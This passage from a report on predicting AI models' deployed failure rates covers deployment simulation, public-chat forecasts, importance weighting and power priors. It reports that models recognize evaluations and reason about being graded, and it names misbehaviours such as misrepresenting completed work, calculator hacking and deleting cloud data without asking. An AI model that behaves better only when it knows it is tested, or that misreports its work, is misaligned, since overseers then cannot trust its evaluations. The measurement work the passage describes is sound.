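A simulated reply can differ from a real one because the simulated environment doesn't match the product, for example if its search tool behaves differently, or because the old conversations don't resemble the new ones. To separate these causes, the study simulated GPT-5.4 twice, first on GPT-5.2's conversations and then on GPT-5.4's own. Since the second simulation uses the right conversations, any gap between its failure rate and the deployed rate comes from the environment. The difference between the two simulations comes from the change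 in conversations.

Differences between the test environment and the product caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst error among the 20 categories would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The two kinds of error can also partly cancel, so a forecast can be accurate by luck. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a sampling pipeline that differed from the one serving real users, which they say they have since fixed.

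This is better news than if the change in conversations had caused the error, because a developer can measure the environment error before release by simulating the already deployed model on its own traffic and comparing the result with the observed rates. When OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 for its GPT-5.6 card, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. Chance could explain most of the disallowed content errors but not several of the misaligned behavior errors.

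The card also switched to predicting how GPT-5.6 Sol would differ from GPT-5.5. It compared simulations of the two models, so that any bias common to both would cancel. Multiplying the old model's deployed rate by the simulated change gives a forecast of the new model's rate. For harassment in GPT-5.4, this gives about 54 per 100,000, closer to the actual 63 than the 37 predicted by the simulation alone. But over the nine categories in the table above, this method improves the forecast about as often as it worsens it.

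Even if the test environment matched deployment perfectly, the conversations would still change over time. In the median category, the deployed rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next. OpenAI's updates to the product's instructions during a deployment may have caused some of that variation. The study concludes that sampling only the most recent traffic would probably have worked better than sampling from the longer windows it used.

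### Tests that models recognize

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users, so its test failure rate may underestimate its failure rate after release. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this *evaluation awareness* has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

In one of three measurements of evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. The copy labeled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It relied largely on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mislabeled mostly involved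 users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The other two measures were based on the model's written reasoning. The model stated that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment-test samples, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how it was being overseen or graded, known as *metagaming* in the study, in 62% to 76% of alignment-test samples, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. On all three measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate.

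These figures show that a model sometimes recognizes a test, but not how many failures this hides, so they don't provide a correction factor. A second model, reading the reasoning, judged that this awareness influenced decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated conversations, but that is not an estimate of the failure rate the first model would have had if it hadn't noticed the test.

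Evaluation awareness also probably doesn't explain why Challenging Prompts did worse than the simulation, and the choice of hard cases is a more likely explanation. The benchmark wasn't among the tests in this comparison, and it consists of real conversations, which OpenAI says largely avoid the problem. Awareness matters more for handwritten and synthetic tests, where it lowers the failure rate while deliberately difficult prompts raise it. A developer who sees only the final rate can't tell which effect is larger.

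### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside auditors don't have ChatGPT's traffic, so the study also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrote the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, modestly above chance.

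Individual errors vary widely around the average of 2.44. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran the same comparison on five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the deployed rate, or a factor of 11 in either direction. An auditor who builds a prior from WildChat alone should therefore let it span about two orders of magnitude.

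The errors were about 37 times larger for six categories connected to using tools or carrying out tasks, such as misrepresenting completed work, than for the rest. This isn't surprising, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages and 3% were only a greeting. But the WildChat conversations elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, even though they date from well before any model was known to do it.

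Auditors usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Without it, the average error on the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

### Coding agents

Simulation is harder when the model acts as an agent, because a single task may involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and websites. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The study therefore used another language model to simulate the tools. The study drew on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, and gave the simulator the original transcript, a copy of the code as it was at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

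In a test of realism, a judge model had to pick the real continuation of a task over a simulated one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation used none of the extra information, and 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, when it used all of it. When the team simulated GPT-5.4 on its own tasks, the misbehavior rates were also close to the real ones. This is stronger evidence, because simulated continuations can look realistic without failing at a realistic rate.

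OpenAI roughly checked its forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol against later use. The simulation predicted that the model would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of its use inside the company found increases of similar size. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applied the same method to more than 54,000 internal tasks and reports about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as for GPT-5.6 Sol. All of these tasks came from OpenAI's own staff, and the GPT-5.6 card warns that they do not directly measure how the model will behave for customers.

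### How far the evidence reaches

These comparisons of forecast and outcome all come from OpenAI, and nobody outside the company can repeat them without its traffic. Williams and colleagues ask other developers to test how well public conversations predict their own models' safety. Sheahan and Carroll ran WildChat prompts through 15 models from four developers, and the resulting ranking closely matched the one from Petri, an automated auditing tool from Anthropic (a rank correlation of 0.97 over the 11 models in both). But they had no deployed rates for the other developers' models, so this result only shows that two tests agree. They also note that their judge was an OpenAI model and may favor related models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

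The same graders produced the forecasts and the outcomes, so the study measures how well the simulation predicts flagged replies, including those flagged by mistake. These false positives can make a forecast look better than it is. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 10 acceptable replies per 100,000. If the true failure rate is 2 per 100,000 in the simulation and 10 per 100,000 in deployment, the forecast is wrong by a factor of 5. But the flagged rates would be 12 and 20, so the study would record an error of only a factor of 1.7.

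A measured deployment failure rate also depends on the graders and sampling method, which change. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated in April that about 56 in 100,000 of the model's replies would violate the harassment policy, but it called the method experimental and sometimes significantly biased. Three months later, the GPT-5.6 card forecast 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its direct comparison of the two models found no significant change in harassment, so most of the drop probably comes from changes to the measurement pipeline. Those changes also kept OpenAI from fairly checking its GPT-5.5 forecasts against what happened after release. A prior has to specify the graders and sampling method it assumes, or later data can't update it properly.

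Finally, none of this evidence covers rare failures. The study's search for unknown misbehavior in GPT-5.4 was designed to catch any type that occurred in at least 2.9 of every 100,000 replies, assuming that it detects every type that appears at least ten times. It found nothing new. The only evidence of its sensitivity is a retrospective test in which it would have caught calculator hacking, a fairly common failure, before GPT-5.1's release. For known kinds of misbehavior, OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure rates below about 1 in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million, and no chance if it depends on a new ability that nobody used in the old conversations.

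## Can test results be reweighted to match real traffic?

Deployment simulation draws its prompts from recent traffic so that they represent real use, but it needs access to that traffic and rarely covers attacks or other uncommon uses. Benchmarks and red teams cover those uses by choosing prompts deliberately. Reweighting corrects their results for this selection by giving more weight to tests that resemble prompts real users often send.

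### Importance weighting

Let P(x) be the probability that a real use presents the input x, Q(x) the probability that a test does, and h(x) the probability that the model fails on x. Then

test failure rate = Σ Q(x) h(x),

deployed failure rate = Σ P(x) h(x).

Multiplying and dividing each term of the second sum by Q(x) gives

deployed failure rate = Σ Q(x) × [P(x) / Q(x)] × h(x).

This is an average over test inputs in which each failure counts w(x) = P(x) / Q(x) times. Statisticians call the method *importance weighting*.

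Suppose a test set has 900 hard prompts and 100 ordinary ones, while real traffic is 1% hard and 99% ordinary. Each hard prompt gets a weight of 0.01 / 0.9, or about 0.011, and each ordinary prompt gets 0.99 / 0.1, or 9.9. If 90 hard prompts and one ordinary prompt fail, the test failure rate is 9.1% and the weighted estimate is about 1.1%. Without the ordinary failure, the estimate would be 0.1%.

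Unequal weights reduce the effective sample size. If all trials have the same variance, the weighted average is as precise as a plain average of

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

trials. Here that is 1,000² / 9,801, or about 102, so the 900 hard prompts add almost nothing to what the developer knows about real traffic. Any correlation between related prompts lowers the number further.

The method also requires Q(x) to be above zero wherever P(x) is, because reweighting can't account for inputs the test could never include. This is called the *support condition*. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025), which reuses existing benchmarks to predict a language model's score on a new one, treats extreme weights as a sign that this condition fails badly. It suggests adding more varied prompts, testing directly on the prompts with abnormal weights, or capping the weights. Capping makes the estimate more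 stable but biases it downward, because it undercounts failures in the traffic that the tests cover least.

Extreme weights show that the test set has too few examples of some kinds of input, but a kind that is missing entirely has no weights. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) simulated this problem for a model's replies rather than its prompts, using 1,000 labeled replies from an old model to evaluate a new one. When the two models' replies barely overlapped, nearly all the weights were close to zero, the weighted correction almost vanished, and the error was large. As a partial check, the raw weights should average about 1 over the test set. A much lower average means that the tests miss part of the traffic.

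### What a test with no failures says about deployment

A developer who sees no failures in 520 independent prompts can say with 95% confidence that the test failure rate is below 0.57%. Kaur shows that this alone puts no upper limit on the deployed failure rate. Suppose the model fails on every input in some set A and on nothing else. If A makes up a millionth of the test distribution, 520 prompts will almost certainly miss it, yet A could make up 99% of real traffic. The developer therefore needs an assumption that links the test distribution to real traffic.

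The simplest is a cap on the weights. If P(x)/Q(x) is never more than M, then

deployed failure rate = Σ Q(x) w(x) h(x) ≤ M × test failure rate.

With M = 10, the 520 clean prompts give an upper limit of 5.7% on the deployed failure rate. With M above 174, the limit exceeds 100% and is uninformative. The failure counts don't help to choose M, which depends entirely on how the test prompts compare with real ones.

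### Operational profiles

Nobody can write down P(x) for individual prompts, because most prompts of any length have never occurred before. A developer can train a classifier to tell test prompts from real ones and turn its odds into weights, or can sort inputs into types and estimate how common each type is. If P_i is the share of traffic in type i and F_i is the failure rate within it,

deployed failure rate = Σ P_i F_i.

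This is importance weighting with the same weight for every test of a type.

Software engineers call the list of shares an *operational profile*. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) describes it as a quantitative description of how people will use a system, and *The Operational Profile* (Musa, 1996) traces the idea to a 1987 book by Musa, Iannino and Okumoto. In an example from Musa's 1999 slides, the first three shares are 0.18 for answered voice calls without a pager, 0.17 for unanswered ones and 0.15 for fax calls.

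Musa wanted tests to resemble real use from the start. When they don't, evaluators can use the same shares to reweight the results afterwards, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes for AI systems.

The Bayesian version puts a distribution on each type's failure rate. Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992), in *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, gave formulas that combine test results with prior assumptions and unequal input probabilities. Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo (2020), in *Reliability Assessment of Service-based Software under Operational Profile Uncertainty*, use a separate Beta distribution for each type. In one of their examples, a service handles 4,000 requests of five types and fails five times. From these counts, the expected failure rate is 0.26% under one profile and 0.52% under another.

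For safety systems that should pass every test, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out a worst-case limit instead. Their main example is the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. At Britain's Sizewell B plant, engineers ran 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of at most one failure per 1,000. The standard calculation assumes that the mix of test emergencies matches the real mix. If it doesn't, and type i had n_i tests with no failures, the limit at confidence 1 − α is approximately

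max(P_i / n_i) × ln(1/α).

The limit is the one a perfectly matched test would give, multiplied by the largest ratio of any input type's share of real traffic to its share of the test. This ratio is the cap M, applied to types instead of single inputs.

Their numerical example has 3,000 failure-free tests in five types, with only six tests of the rarest type. If real demands have the same mix of types as the tests, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. If the rarest type makes up 10.2% of real demands instead of 0.2%, the approximate limit is 51 times higher, so the 3,000 tests count as only about 59 (3,000 / 51). An exact calculation gives a limit of 4.0%, or 40 times higher. Running 300 more tests of the rarest type, a 10% increase in testing, would have kept the limit at 0.22%.

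### A worked example

Suppose a developer sorts the use of a chatbot into three types, with invented shares and test results, and gives each type a Jeffreys prior:

| Type of use | Share of traffic | Failures in tests | Mean failure rate | Expected failures per 100,000 real uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0 of 10,000 | 0.005% | 5.0 |
| Sensitive | 0.09% | 2 of 1,000 | 0.25% | 0.2 |
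| Adversarial | 0.01% | 60 of 1,000 | 6.0% | 0.6 |
| All | 100% | 62 of 12,000 | | 5.8 |

To get the whole prior, the developer draws a failure rate from each type's Beta distribution, multiplies each rate by that type's share, adds the three results, and repeats this many times. The mean is 5.8 failures per 100,000 uses, with a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 26. The pooled test failure rate, 62 in 12,000, is about 517 per 100,000, roughly 90 times the prior mean.

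Ordinary use accounts for 86% of that mean and more than 99.9% of the variance, although none of the ordinary-use tests failed. The 5.0 failures expected from ordinary use come entirely from the half failure that the Jeffreys prior adds. A uniform prior, which adds one failure, would nearly double the overall mean to 10.9.

More red-teaming would hardly reduce the uncertainty in this prior. If the developer ran 10,000 adversarial tests instead of 1,000 and 600 of them failed, the standard deviation would fall by less than a hundredth of a percent. If the developer ran 100,000 ordinary tests with no failures, the mean would drop to 1.3 per 100,000 and the top of the interval would drop from 26 to a little over 3. Each type of prompt contributes its share of traffic multiplied by the uncertainty in its failure rate, so adversarial prompts, at 0.01% of traffic, add little even when their failure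 rate is very uncertain.

*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (Haensel, Adriano and colleagues, 2020) allocates tests for self-driving cars on this principle. With a uniform prior on each type's failure rate and no failures in t_i tests of type i, the estimated overall failure rate is Σ P_i / (2 + t_i). For a fixed number of tests, this sum is smallest when 2 + t_i is proportional to the square root of P_i. With the shares in the table, about 96% of the tests should cover ordinary use.

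That allocation treats all failures as equally bad. Haensel and colleagues also multiply each scenario's failure rate by its severity. If an adversarial failure did as much harm as 1,000 ordinary ones, adversarial use would account for about 99% of the expected harm in the example, and red-teaming would be the best use of additional tests. A developer should build separate priors for minor and severe failures, since a single rate would hide the difference.

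### How far benchmarks are from real prompts

Kaur measured how closely two public collections of harmful requests, AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400), resemble 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of about a million chatbot conversations. One measurement compared words, and another compared *embeddings*, lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent a text's meaning. The average similarity among benchmark prompts was 0.18 by words and 0.19 by embeddings. Between benchmark prompts and user queries, it was less than a third as high, at 0.057 and 0.055.

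The two benchmarks also differ from each other about as much as they differ from the user queries. Measured over whole distributions, the distance between the benchmarks is 0.014 to 0.022, and their distance from the user queries is 0.014 to 0.020. Agreement between the benchmarks is therefore not evidence that either represents deployment. Kaur concludes that the benchmarks cover a narrow and partly overlapping region of adversarial prompts.

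These distances can't serve as weights. We can't tell from an average similarity of 0.055 how many users send prompts like those in AdvBench, and queries about unrelated topics would also have little in common with one another. Nor does the measurement show how close AdvBench is to real attacks, because LMSYS-Chat-1M samples mostly ordinary use. Kaur points out that a benchmark could be far from ordinary prompts and close to what attackers send, as its designers intended. Checking this would take a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none. In the worked example, the measurement is a good reason not to use AdvBench results for the ordinary 99.9%, but it doesn't show whether they suit the adversarial 0.01%.

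### When the traffic shares are wrong

Before release, the shares have to come from an earlier model's traffic or a guess. In the example, raising the adversarial share from 0.01% to 0.1% would raise the prior mean from 5.8 to 11.3 failures per 100,000, and raising it to 1% would bring the mean to about 66. Errors of this size in the share matter far more than whether there are 1,000 or 10,000 adversarial tests.

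Studies of conventional software disagree about how much errors in the profile affect reliability estimates. Pietrantuono and colleagues report that Musa found the error in estimated reliability was less than a fifth of the error in the profile in 99.4% of the configurations he examined. *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*, which used randomly generated programs and four reliability models, found that the error in the estimate grew nonlinearly with the error in the profile. Pietrantuono and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the different models and cases.

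Another reason, suggested by the formula, is that errors in the shares matter more when failure rates differ more between types. The errors add up to zero across types, so they cancel if every type fails equally often. In the example, the adversarial failure rate is about 1,200 times the ordinary one.

Pietrantuono and colleagues include uncertainty about the shares in the prior by using a *Dirichlet distribution*, which extends the Beta distribution to several categories and is also updated by adding counts. If a developer finds 10 adversarial prompts in a random sample of 100,000, the 95% interval for their share is roughly 0.005% to 0.018%. That uncertainty is modest, but the interval assumes the labels are correct. False positives matter here, as they do for graders. If the true share is 0.01%, a classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary prompts would report a share of about 0.11%,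 eleven times the true value.

Shares also change over time, and old data can hide the change. Pietrantuono and colleagues keep several versions of the profile, based on histories of different lengths, and choose the one that best predicts the latest requests. In a simulation where the profile changed after 800 requests, a version that ignored the history did better for about the next 5,200 requests. A developer deciding how much of the old model's traffic to use faces the same choice, but can't check it against the new model's traffic until after release.

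### New features and users who adapt

A new product feature can break the support condition, because the old tests and traffic contain no uses of the feature. Haensel and colleagues study a similar case, in which self-driving cars move to a new city. They combine driving data from the whole fleet to update the profile quickly, then either run enough extra tests to keep the estimated risk below a limit or allocate a fixed number of tests to where they reduce the risk most.

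The stratified formula at least makes the gap visible. Leaving a new feature out of the sum would mean assuming that it never fails, whereas the Jeffreys prior gives an untested feature a mean failure rate of 50%. If the feature has 1% of traffic, it adds 500 expected failures per 100,000, about 86 times the total for everything else in the example. A hundred tests with no failures would cut the 500 to about 5. The 50% is almost certainly too pessimistic, and a developer could replace it with results from similar features or with experts' estimates.

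Reweighting also assumes that people choose their prompts without regard to whether the model will fail, but attackers look for prompts that make it fail. If one attacker publishes a jailbreak that works 90% of the time and all the others copy it, adversarial prompts would add 9 failures per 100,000 prompts instead of 0.6, even if they remain 0.01% of traffic. If the jailbreak's success also attracts more attackers, failures would rise in proportion to the added attack traffic. Real attackers could instead be less skilled than the red team, and the test would then overestimate their success. Neither the traffic shares nor the red team's failure count shows which is more likely.

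### When failure rates differ within a type

Even with correct shares, the sum is right only if the tests within each type resemble the real uses of that type. Pietrantuono and colleagues assume that a change in use changes the shares of the types but not the mix of inputs within each type, and they acknowledge that such convenient assumptions may be wrong.

To reweight test results to match real traffic, a developer would have to know how often prompts as hard as the test's occur in that traffic. GPT-5.4 failed 21% of the harassment prompts in OpenAI's Challenging Prompts. If prompts that hard caused all of the model's 63 harassing replies per 100,000 in real use, they would make up about 0.3% of traffic. The same calculation for violence gives about 0.08%. A classifier that detects conversations about harassment or violence wouldn't measure these shares, because it would also count the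 many easy prompts on those topics.

Reweighting prompts also doesn't help if the same prompt has a different chance of failing in the product. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested this with a model that predicts which customers will leave a service. Importance weighting estimated the model's performance accurately when the mix of customers changed, but its error was much larger when a data fault made recorded activity differ from real activity. A method that kept the known outcomes and adjusted only the recorded inputs did well with the data fault, but badly when customers' behavior had really changed. Likewise, most of the largest errors in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 simulation came from differences between the test environment and the product, which no choice of weights would have corrected.

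Dividing the traffic into finer types makes the inputs within each type more alike, but it leaves fewer tests per type, so the priors start to dominate the estimate. Suppose the developer splits the same 10,000 clean tests of ordinary use across 100 equal types, with 100 tests each. The Jeffreys prior now adds half a failure to every type, 50 in all, and the expected failure rate for ordinary use rises from 5 to about 495 per 100,000. Bishop and Povyakalo's limit avoids this problem. When the profiles match, it is the same for 100 types with 100 clean tests each as for a single type with 10,000 clean tests.

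A developer who wants a full prior can instead use a *hierarchical model*, which treats the failure rates of all types as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from all the tests together. The estimate for a type with few tests then depends mostly on the results for other types. This works well when the types are alike, but it can badly underestimate the failure rate of a type that is unlike the others.

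## What does a power prior do to test data, and what does it leave uncorrected?

Reweighting corrects for differences that a developer can measure, such as each prompt type's share of traffic. But the test prompts may still be harder or easier than real prompts of the same type, and the developer may not know which. The Beta-binomial rule doesn't account for this uncertainty, because it counts every test trial as heavily as a real use. A power prior lets each test trial count as a fraction of a real use.

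### Raising the likelihood to a power

Power priors come from medical statistics, where researchers often have data from an earlier, similar study. *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models* (Ibrahim and Chen, 2000) gives an example from animal tests for cancer. If 4 of 50 animals exposed to a chemical develop a tumor and none of 50 unexposed animals do, the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.12). But if that tumor almost never appeared in unexposed animals across many past experiments, four cases look much more serious. Ignoring the past animals discards useful evidence, but giving them full weight assumes that the old experiments match the new one exactly.

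Ibrahim and Chen's compromise is the prior

π(p | test data) ∝ L(p; test data)^a0 × π0(p).

Here p is the unknown failure rate and L is the likelihood of the test data. The *initial prior*, π0, describes what the developer believed before the test. The *discount weight*, a0, is a number from 0 to 1. The formula is the ordinary Bayesian update when a0 = 1 and reduces to the initial prior when a0 = 0. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* gives the usual reason for capping a0 at 1, which is that it generally makes no sense to give old data more weight than current data.

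For failure counts, the result is another Beta distribution. If y of n independent trials fail, the likelihood raised to the power a0 is

p^(a0 × y) × (1 − p)^(a0 × (n − y)).

Multiplying by a Beta(a, b) initial prior adds the exponents, as in the ordinary rule, and gives

**Beta(a + a0 × y, b + a0 × (n − y)).**

*Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* uses the same formula to carry the results of an adult trial over to a trial in children.

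*From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gives the effective sample size of a power prior with a fixed a0 as approximately a0 × n, where n is the number of test trials. At a0 = 0.1, 300 test prompts count as 30. A smaller a0 can also correct for correlated trials, since dividing n by a design effect of 3.4 is the same as setting a0 to 1/3.4, or about 0.29. A developer who has already replaced n by its effective sample size should therefore use a0 only for doubts about the test's relevance to deployment, or they will correct for the correlation twice.

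### Seventeen failures in 300 prompts

Suppose that 17 of 300 test prompts produce failures, a test failure rate of 5.7%. With the Jeffreys prior as the initial prior, the formula gives:

| a0 | Prior for the deployed failure rate | Trials the test is worth | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(17.5, 283.5) | 300 | 5.8% | 3.5% to 8.7% |
| 0.1 | Beta(2.2, 28.8) | 30 | 7.1% | 1.0% to 18% |
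| 0.01 | Beta(0.67, 3.33) | 3 | 16.8% | 0.1% to 60% |
| 0 | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 50% | 0.2% to 99.8% |

Suppose also that the testers chose hard prompts and the deployed failure rate is 0.03%. Discounting the test widens the interval, as it should, but it also moves the mean further from the true rate. At 10 million replies a day, the model would produce about 3,000 failures. The prior mean implies about 580,000 with a0 = 1 and about 1.7 million with a0 = 0.01.

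To see why, write the mean as a weighted average:

mean = W × (y / n) + (1 − W) × a / (a + b), with W = a0 × n / (a + b + a0 × n).

The mean of the power prior is a weighted average of the test failure rate, 5.7%, and the mean of the initial prior, 50%. The weight W on the test failure rate is 99.7% at a0 = 1, 96.8% at a0 = 0.1 and 75% at a0 = 0.01. Whatever a0 is, the mean stays between 5.7% and 50%, so it can't reach 0.03%.

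Widening the prior doesn't put much probability near the true rate either. At a0 = 0.1, the prior probability of a deployed rate below 1 in 1,000 is about 0.02%. At a0 = 0.01 it is 2.3%, and no value of a0 raises it above 3%.

The power prior's center stays near the test failure rate because a0 shrinks failures and successes by the same factor. Seventeen failures in 300 become 1.7 in 30 when a0 is 0.1, and 0.17 in 3 when a0 is 0.01. When Ibrahim and Chen lowered the typical value of a0 for a simulated data set of 200 observations, the prior became flatter but its peak hardly moved. In the example of 17 failures, with a uniform initial prior, the peak stays at exactly 17/300 for every a0 above zero.

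Importance weighting can move the center because it gives hard and ordinary prompts different weights. Survey statisticians sometimes do something similar by making the power inversely proportional to the probability of selection (de Carvalho and Ibrahim, 2020, *On the normalized power prior*). A single a0 for the whole test can't make this correction.

Discounting the test data does make a wrong prior easier to correct after release. If the first 10,000 real replies contain 3 failures, the mean estimated failure rate falls to 0.20% with a0 = 1, 0.05% with a0 = 0.1 and 0.04% with a0 = 0.01. But a developer has to decide whether to release the model before those replies arrive, using the uncorrected prior.

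### What the initial prior contributes

The 50% in the weighted average is the mean of the Jeffreys prior. If the developer uses a better initial prior, discounting the test data moves the mean toward that prior's mean instead.

Suppose the previous model's deployed failure rate suggests a Beta(0.5, 999.5) initial prior, with a mean of 0.05% and the weight of 1,000 real uses. Adding the same 17 failures in 300 gives a mean of 1.3% at a0 = 1, 0.21% at a0 = 0.1 and 0.07% at a0 = 0.01. Here a heavier discount brings the prior closer to the deployed rate of 0.03%. The improvement comes entirely from the previous model's record, and the discount only keeps the red-team result from outweighing it.

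The more a developer discounts the test data, the more the initial prior matters, even if it was chosen by default. At a0 = 0.01, replacing the Jeffreys prior with a uniform one raises the mean from 16.8% to 23.4%. At a0 = 1, the same change raises it only from 5.8% to 6.0%.

### Several test sets

A developer usually has several sets of test results, some more relevant than others. Ibrahim and Chen extend the power prior by giving each set its own weight. For failure counts, the prior becomes

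Beta(a + Σ a0_k × y_k, b + Σ a0_k × (n_k − y_k)),

where set k has y_k failures in n_k trials and weight a0_k. Ye, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis*, suggest that researchers split data collected over a long period into several sets, so that the data within each are alike. A developer could do the same with tests of successive versions of a model.

In this invented example, the weights are also made up:

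| Source | Failures | Weight (a0) | Failures added to the prior | Trials added to the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys prior | – | – | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red-team prompts | 17 of 300 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 3 |
| Handwritten benchmark | 2 of 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 50 |
| Replies simulated on past traffic | 40 of 100,000 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 2,000 |
| Total | | | 1.57 | 2,054 |

The prior mean is 1.57 / 2,054, or 0.076%. The red-team prompts provide only 3 of the 2,054 trials but about a tenth of the failures. If the developer raised the prompts' weight to 0.1, the prompts would contribute 1.7 failures and 30 trials, and the mean would nearly double to 0.15%. A test set with a tiny effective sample size can therefore still distort the prior if its failure rate is very high.

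### Uncertain relevance and known bias

A power prior makes sense when the developer has no reason to think the deployed failure rate is more likely to be above the test failure rate than below it. Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2023) point out in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* that when estimates follow a normal distribution, a power prior with a fixed a0 is equivalent to a hierarchical model with a fixed variance between studies.

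Suppose that the test estimates its own failure rate with variance s². The deployed rate differs from the test rate by a random amount with mean zero and variance d². With no other information, the prior for the deployed rate is centered on the test estimate and has variance s² + d². A power prior has the same center and variance s² / a0. The two are identical if

a0 = s² / (s² + d²).

The calculation works only because the gap between the two rates has a mean of zero. If the deployed rate is usually lower than the test rate, the prior's center also has to move down, which a0 can't do.

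Under this formula, a0 should fall as the test grows, because more prompts reduce s² but don't change d². A developer who runs 30,000 prompts instead of 300, sees 1,700 failures and keeps a0 at 0.1 gets a 95% interval of 4.9% to 6.5%. The extra prompts have made the prior for the deployed rate much narrower, although they contain no information about how far that rate lies from the test rate.

Kaur treats statistical sufficiency (the sample is large enough) and distributional validity (the test inputs represent those in deployment) as separate requirements for an evaluation. A small a0 reduces the effective sample size, but it doesn't make the inputs more representative.

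Red-team data can fall on either side of this line, depending on which deployed rate the developer wants to predict:

- **Failures across all traffic.** A benchmark of hard cases, such as OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, overstates this rate by design. The developer knows the direction of this bias before seeing any results, and a power prior is the wrong tool for it.
- **Failures when real attackers use the model.** As noted earlier, real attackers may succeed more or less often than the red team. If the developer can't say which is more likely, and the red team's trial unit matches the attackers' (a single attempt, for example), a power prior is reasonable.

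In the previous section's reweighting example, adversarial use made up 0.01% of traffic, and 60 of 1,000 adversarial tests failed. Discounting only those tests with a0 = 0.1 gives Beta(6.5, 94.5). The mean failure rate for adversarial use rises from 6.0% to 6.4%, and its 95% interval widens from 4.7–7.6% to 2.5–12%. Multiplying by the 0.01% share is still necessary, because the discount doesn't correct for how rare adversarial use is.

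When the developer knows the direction and rough size of the bias, the correction should come before the discount. Suppose past releases suggest that a benchmark's failure rate is about 150 times the deployed rate, as it was for hate in GPT-5.4. The developer can draw from the discounted Beta(2.2, 28.8) distribution and divide each draw by 150. This prior has a mean of 0.047% and a 95% interval of about 0.007% to 0.12%, which includes the deployed rate of 0.03% assumed above.

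Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the ratio of 150 as exact, although the ratio for hate varied widely between models. Williams and colleagues estimated the relationship between benchmark and deployed rates by fitting a straight line to their logarithms for earlier models. A full prior would also need a distribution for the ratio, which a0 doesn't provide.

### Making the discount weight uncertain

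Developers rarely know what a0 should be. Ibrahim and Chen proposed treating it as another unknown with its own prior, usually a Beta distribution. They multiplied this prior by the formula for a fixed a0:

L(p; test data)^a0 × π0(p) × π(a0).

This version has an error that later authors corrected. For each value of a0, the total area under L^a0 × π0 is

c(a0) = ∫ L(p; test data)^a0 × π0(p) dp.

Dividing by this area, the *normalizing constant* c(a0), turns the curve into a probability distribution over p. If a0 is fixed, c(a0) is also fixed and can be left out. If a0 can vary, c(a0) varies with it, and leaving it out changes how probable each value of a0 is.

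According to Ye and colleagues, the test data alone change the distribution of a0, before anyone has compared them with deployment. Integrating the formula over p gives π(a0) × c(a0) instead of the π(a0) that the developer chose. For count data, de Carvalho and Ibrahim prove that c(a0) always falls as a0 rises, so the error shifts the distribution toward heavier discounting.

Second, the answer depends on how the developer writes the likelihood. It can be the probability of 17 failures in 300 trials in one particular order or in any order. The second probability is larger by a factor of about 2 × 10^27, the number of possible orders. This factor contains no information about the failure rate, and with a fixed a0 it cancels. In the formula without c(a0), it is raised to the power a0 and doesn't cancel. With a Jeffreys initial prior and a uniform prior on a0, the 17-in-300 data make a0 = 1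 less probable than a0 = 0 by a factor of about 220 if the likelihood ignores order, and about 5 × 10^29 if it specifies the order.

The *normalized power prior* divides by c(a0):

π(p, a0 | test data) = L(p; test data)^a0 × π0(p) × π(a0) / c(a0).

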